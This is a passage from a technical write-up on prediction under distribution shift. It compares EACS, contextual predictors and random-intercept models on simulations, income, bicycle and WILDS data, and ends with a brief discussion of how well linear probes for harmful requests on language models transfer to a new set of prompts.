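On the bicycle data, EACS had about 4% lower error than least squares, and the contextual predictor had 13% lower error. Invariant causal prediction found no invariant set on any split, so it predicted the same value for every hour. On the income data, all the differences were small compared with the variation between test splits.

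Flexibility can increase error when the new environment is unusual. When a fixed summary replaced the learned one, the contextual predictor's error on income rose to 1.18, mainly because of Alaska, where its error was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for least squares. Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states, so the contextual predictor extrapolated its coefficients. EACS can only choose or average predictors it has already fitted, which limits this kind of error.

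Simulations showed the same pattern. When the training shifts covered the later ones, the contextual predictor had a lower error than EACS (1.81 against 2.11). When the developer added eight irrelevant inputs, the contextual predictor's error rose to 3.02, while EACS's error rose only to 2.15.

### Same inputs, different best heads

Unlabelled inputs can't always identify the best head. In the example with C1 and C2, extra noise could enter either X or the hidden cause C1. Either way, the variance of X rises by the same amount, and the variance of C2 and its covariance with X don't change. If all the variables are Gaussian, the two environments have identical input distributions.

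Since X + C2 equals C1 plus noise, a natural predictor is C2 + b(X + C2). The table gives the best weight b when the extra noise has variance 8.

| Where the extra noise enters | Best b | Risk at best b | Risk at b = 0.5 | Risk of C2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| X | 0.1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 2 |
| C1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 10 |

The developer should almost ignore X when the noise enters X, but X is more valuable than before when the noise enters C1. Unlabelled inputs provide the same information in both noisy environments, so any rule based on them must lead to the same choice in both. Under squared loss, no predictor of any form can have an average risk below 3.5 across the two environments, even though 1.9 is possible in each separately. Zuo and Wang confirmed in simulations that EACS could not match the better fixed predictor under both shifts, and the contextual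 predictor has the same limit.

With a fairly small number of labels, the developer could tell whether the noise entered X or C1, because the covariance of X and Y is 0 if it entered X and 8 if it entered C1. Without labels, the developer needs outside knowledge, such as a record that somebody replaced the instrument that measures X.

### Modelling differences between environments

Sometimes the environment affects the label directly. Two hospitals may apply different diagnostic criteria to identical scans, so no encoder of the scan can make p(y|φ) the same in both. In *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, Slavutsky and Blei (2026) give each environment its own intercept. The score is wᵀφ(x) + γ_e, where γ_e is normal with mean zero and variance σ². They fit the encoder, the head and σ² together on the training environments. For a new environment, they average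 the prediction over the fitted distribution of γ_e, so the method uses no inputs or labels from that environment.

For yes-or-no labels, the method still deploys one fixed head. The distribution of γ_e is symmetric around zero, so averaging over it moves the probabilities towards ½ but never changes which label is more likely. With σ = 2, for example, a score of 2 gives a probability of about 78% instead of 88%. Any gain in accuracy therefore comes from training, when the intercepts can absorb differences between hospitals that the encoder might otherwise fit.

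Slavutsky and Blei aim for low average risk over environments from the same population as the training ones, rather than protection against the worst case. As the number of training environments grows, pooled ERM with a sufficiently flexible model approaches the same optimum, so explicit modelling should help most when there are few environments.

In one reported simulation, ERM stays well above the best possible risk, while the proposed method almost reaches it. But all the variables are jointly Gaussian, so pooled least squares would find the best prediction given enough environments. ERM's shortfall must come from something else, such as the limited number of environments or the way the comparison estimates the error variance.

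They also tested the method on two datasets from WILDS. In one, the task is to predict whether a molecule is active in a laboratory test, and the molecules used for evaluation have core structures absent from the training data. The table gives mean accuracy on four such laboratory tests and its variation between repetitions.

| Laboratory test | ERM | IRM | Random intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBA-588342 | 81.0% ± 18.8 | 86.2% ± 7.0 | 90.8% ± 0.7 |
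| PCBA-686979 | 79.0% ± 3.6 | 72.1% ± 15.1 | 82.8% ± 0.0 |
| PCBA-504332 | 64.9% ± 25.2 | 65.3% ± 18.6 | 86.6% ± 0.0 |
| PCBA-686978 | 65.4% ± 20.4 | 72.7% ± 3.0 | 77.1% ± 0.2 |

The random-intercept model has the highest accuracy on all four tests, and its accuracy hardly varies between repetitions, but a constant prediction would also produce stable accuracy. If 13.4% of the molecules in the third test are active, assigning every molecule a probability of 13.4% would match the model's 86.6% accuracy, with a log loss of 0.394 compared with the model's 0.425. The comparison has no constant baseline, so it does not rule out that the model is effectively making a constant prediction. The accuracy of the ERM and IRM models varied by up to 25 points, which suggests that they were poorly tuned or unstable.

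On the other dataset, tissue slides from held-out hospitals, the random-intercept model also had the highest accuracy and the lowest log loss. All methods used the same small convolutional network.

### Probes on a different dataset

A linear probe on a language model has the same problem when the prompts change but the model doesn't. For example, Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests to base models, and they did worse on his second set of prompts, which includes benign prompts that sound harmful. He didn't use labels from the second set to refit the probes for this test.

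The drop could occur because the activations lack the information or because the probe uses the wrong direction. As with image features, refitting on labelled prompts from the second set would show which. If the direction is wrong, a developer could try using invariant pairs, such as the same harmless question in neutral and in alarming words, to remove the model's response to tone before fitting the probe.
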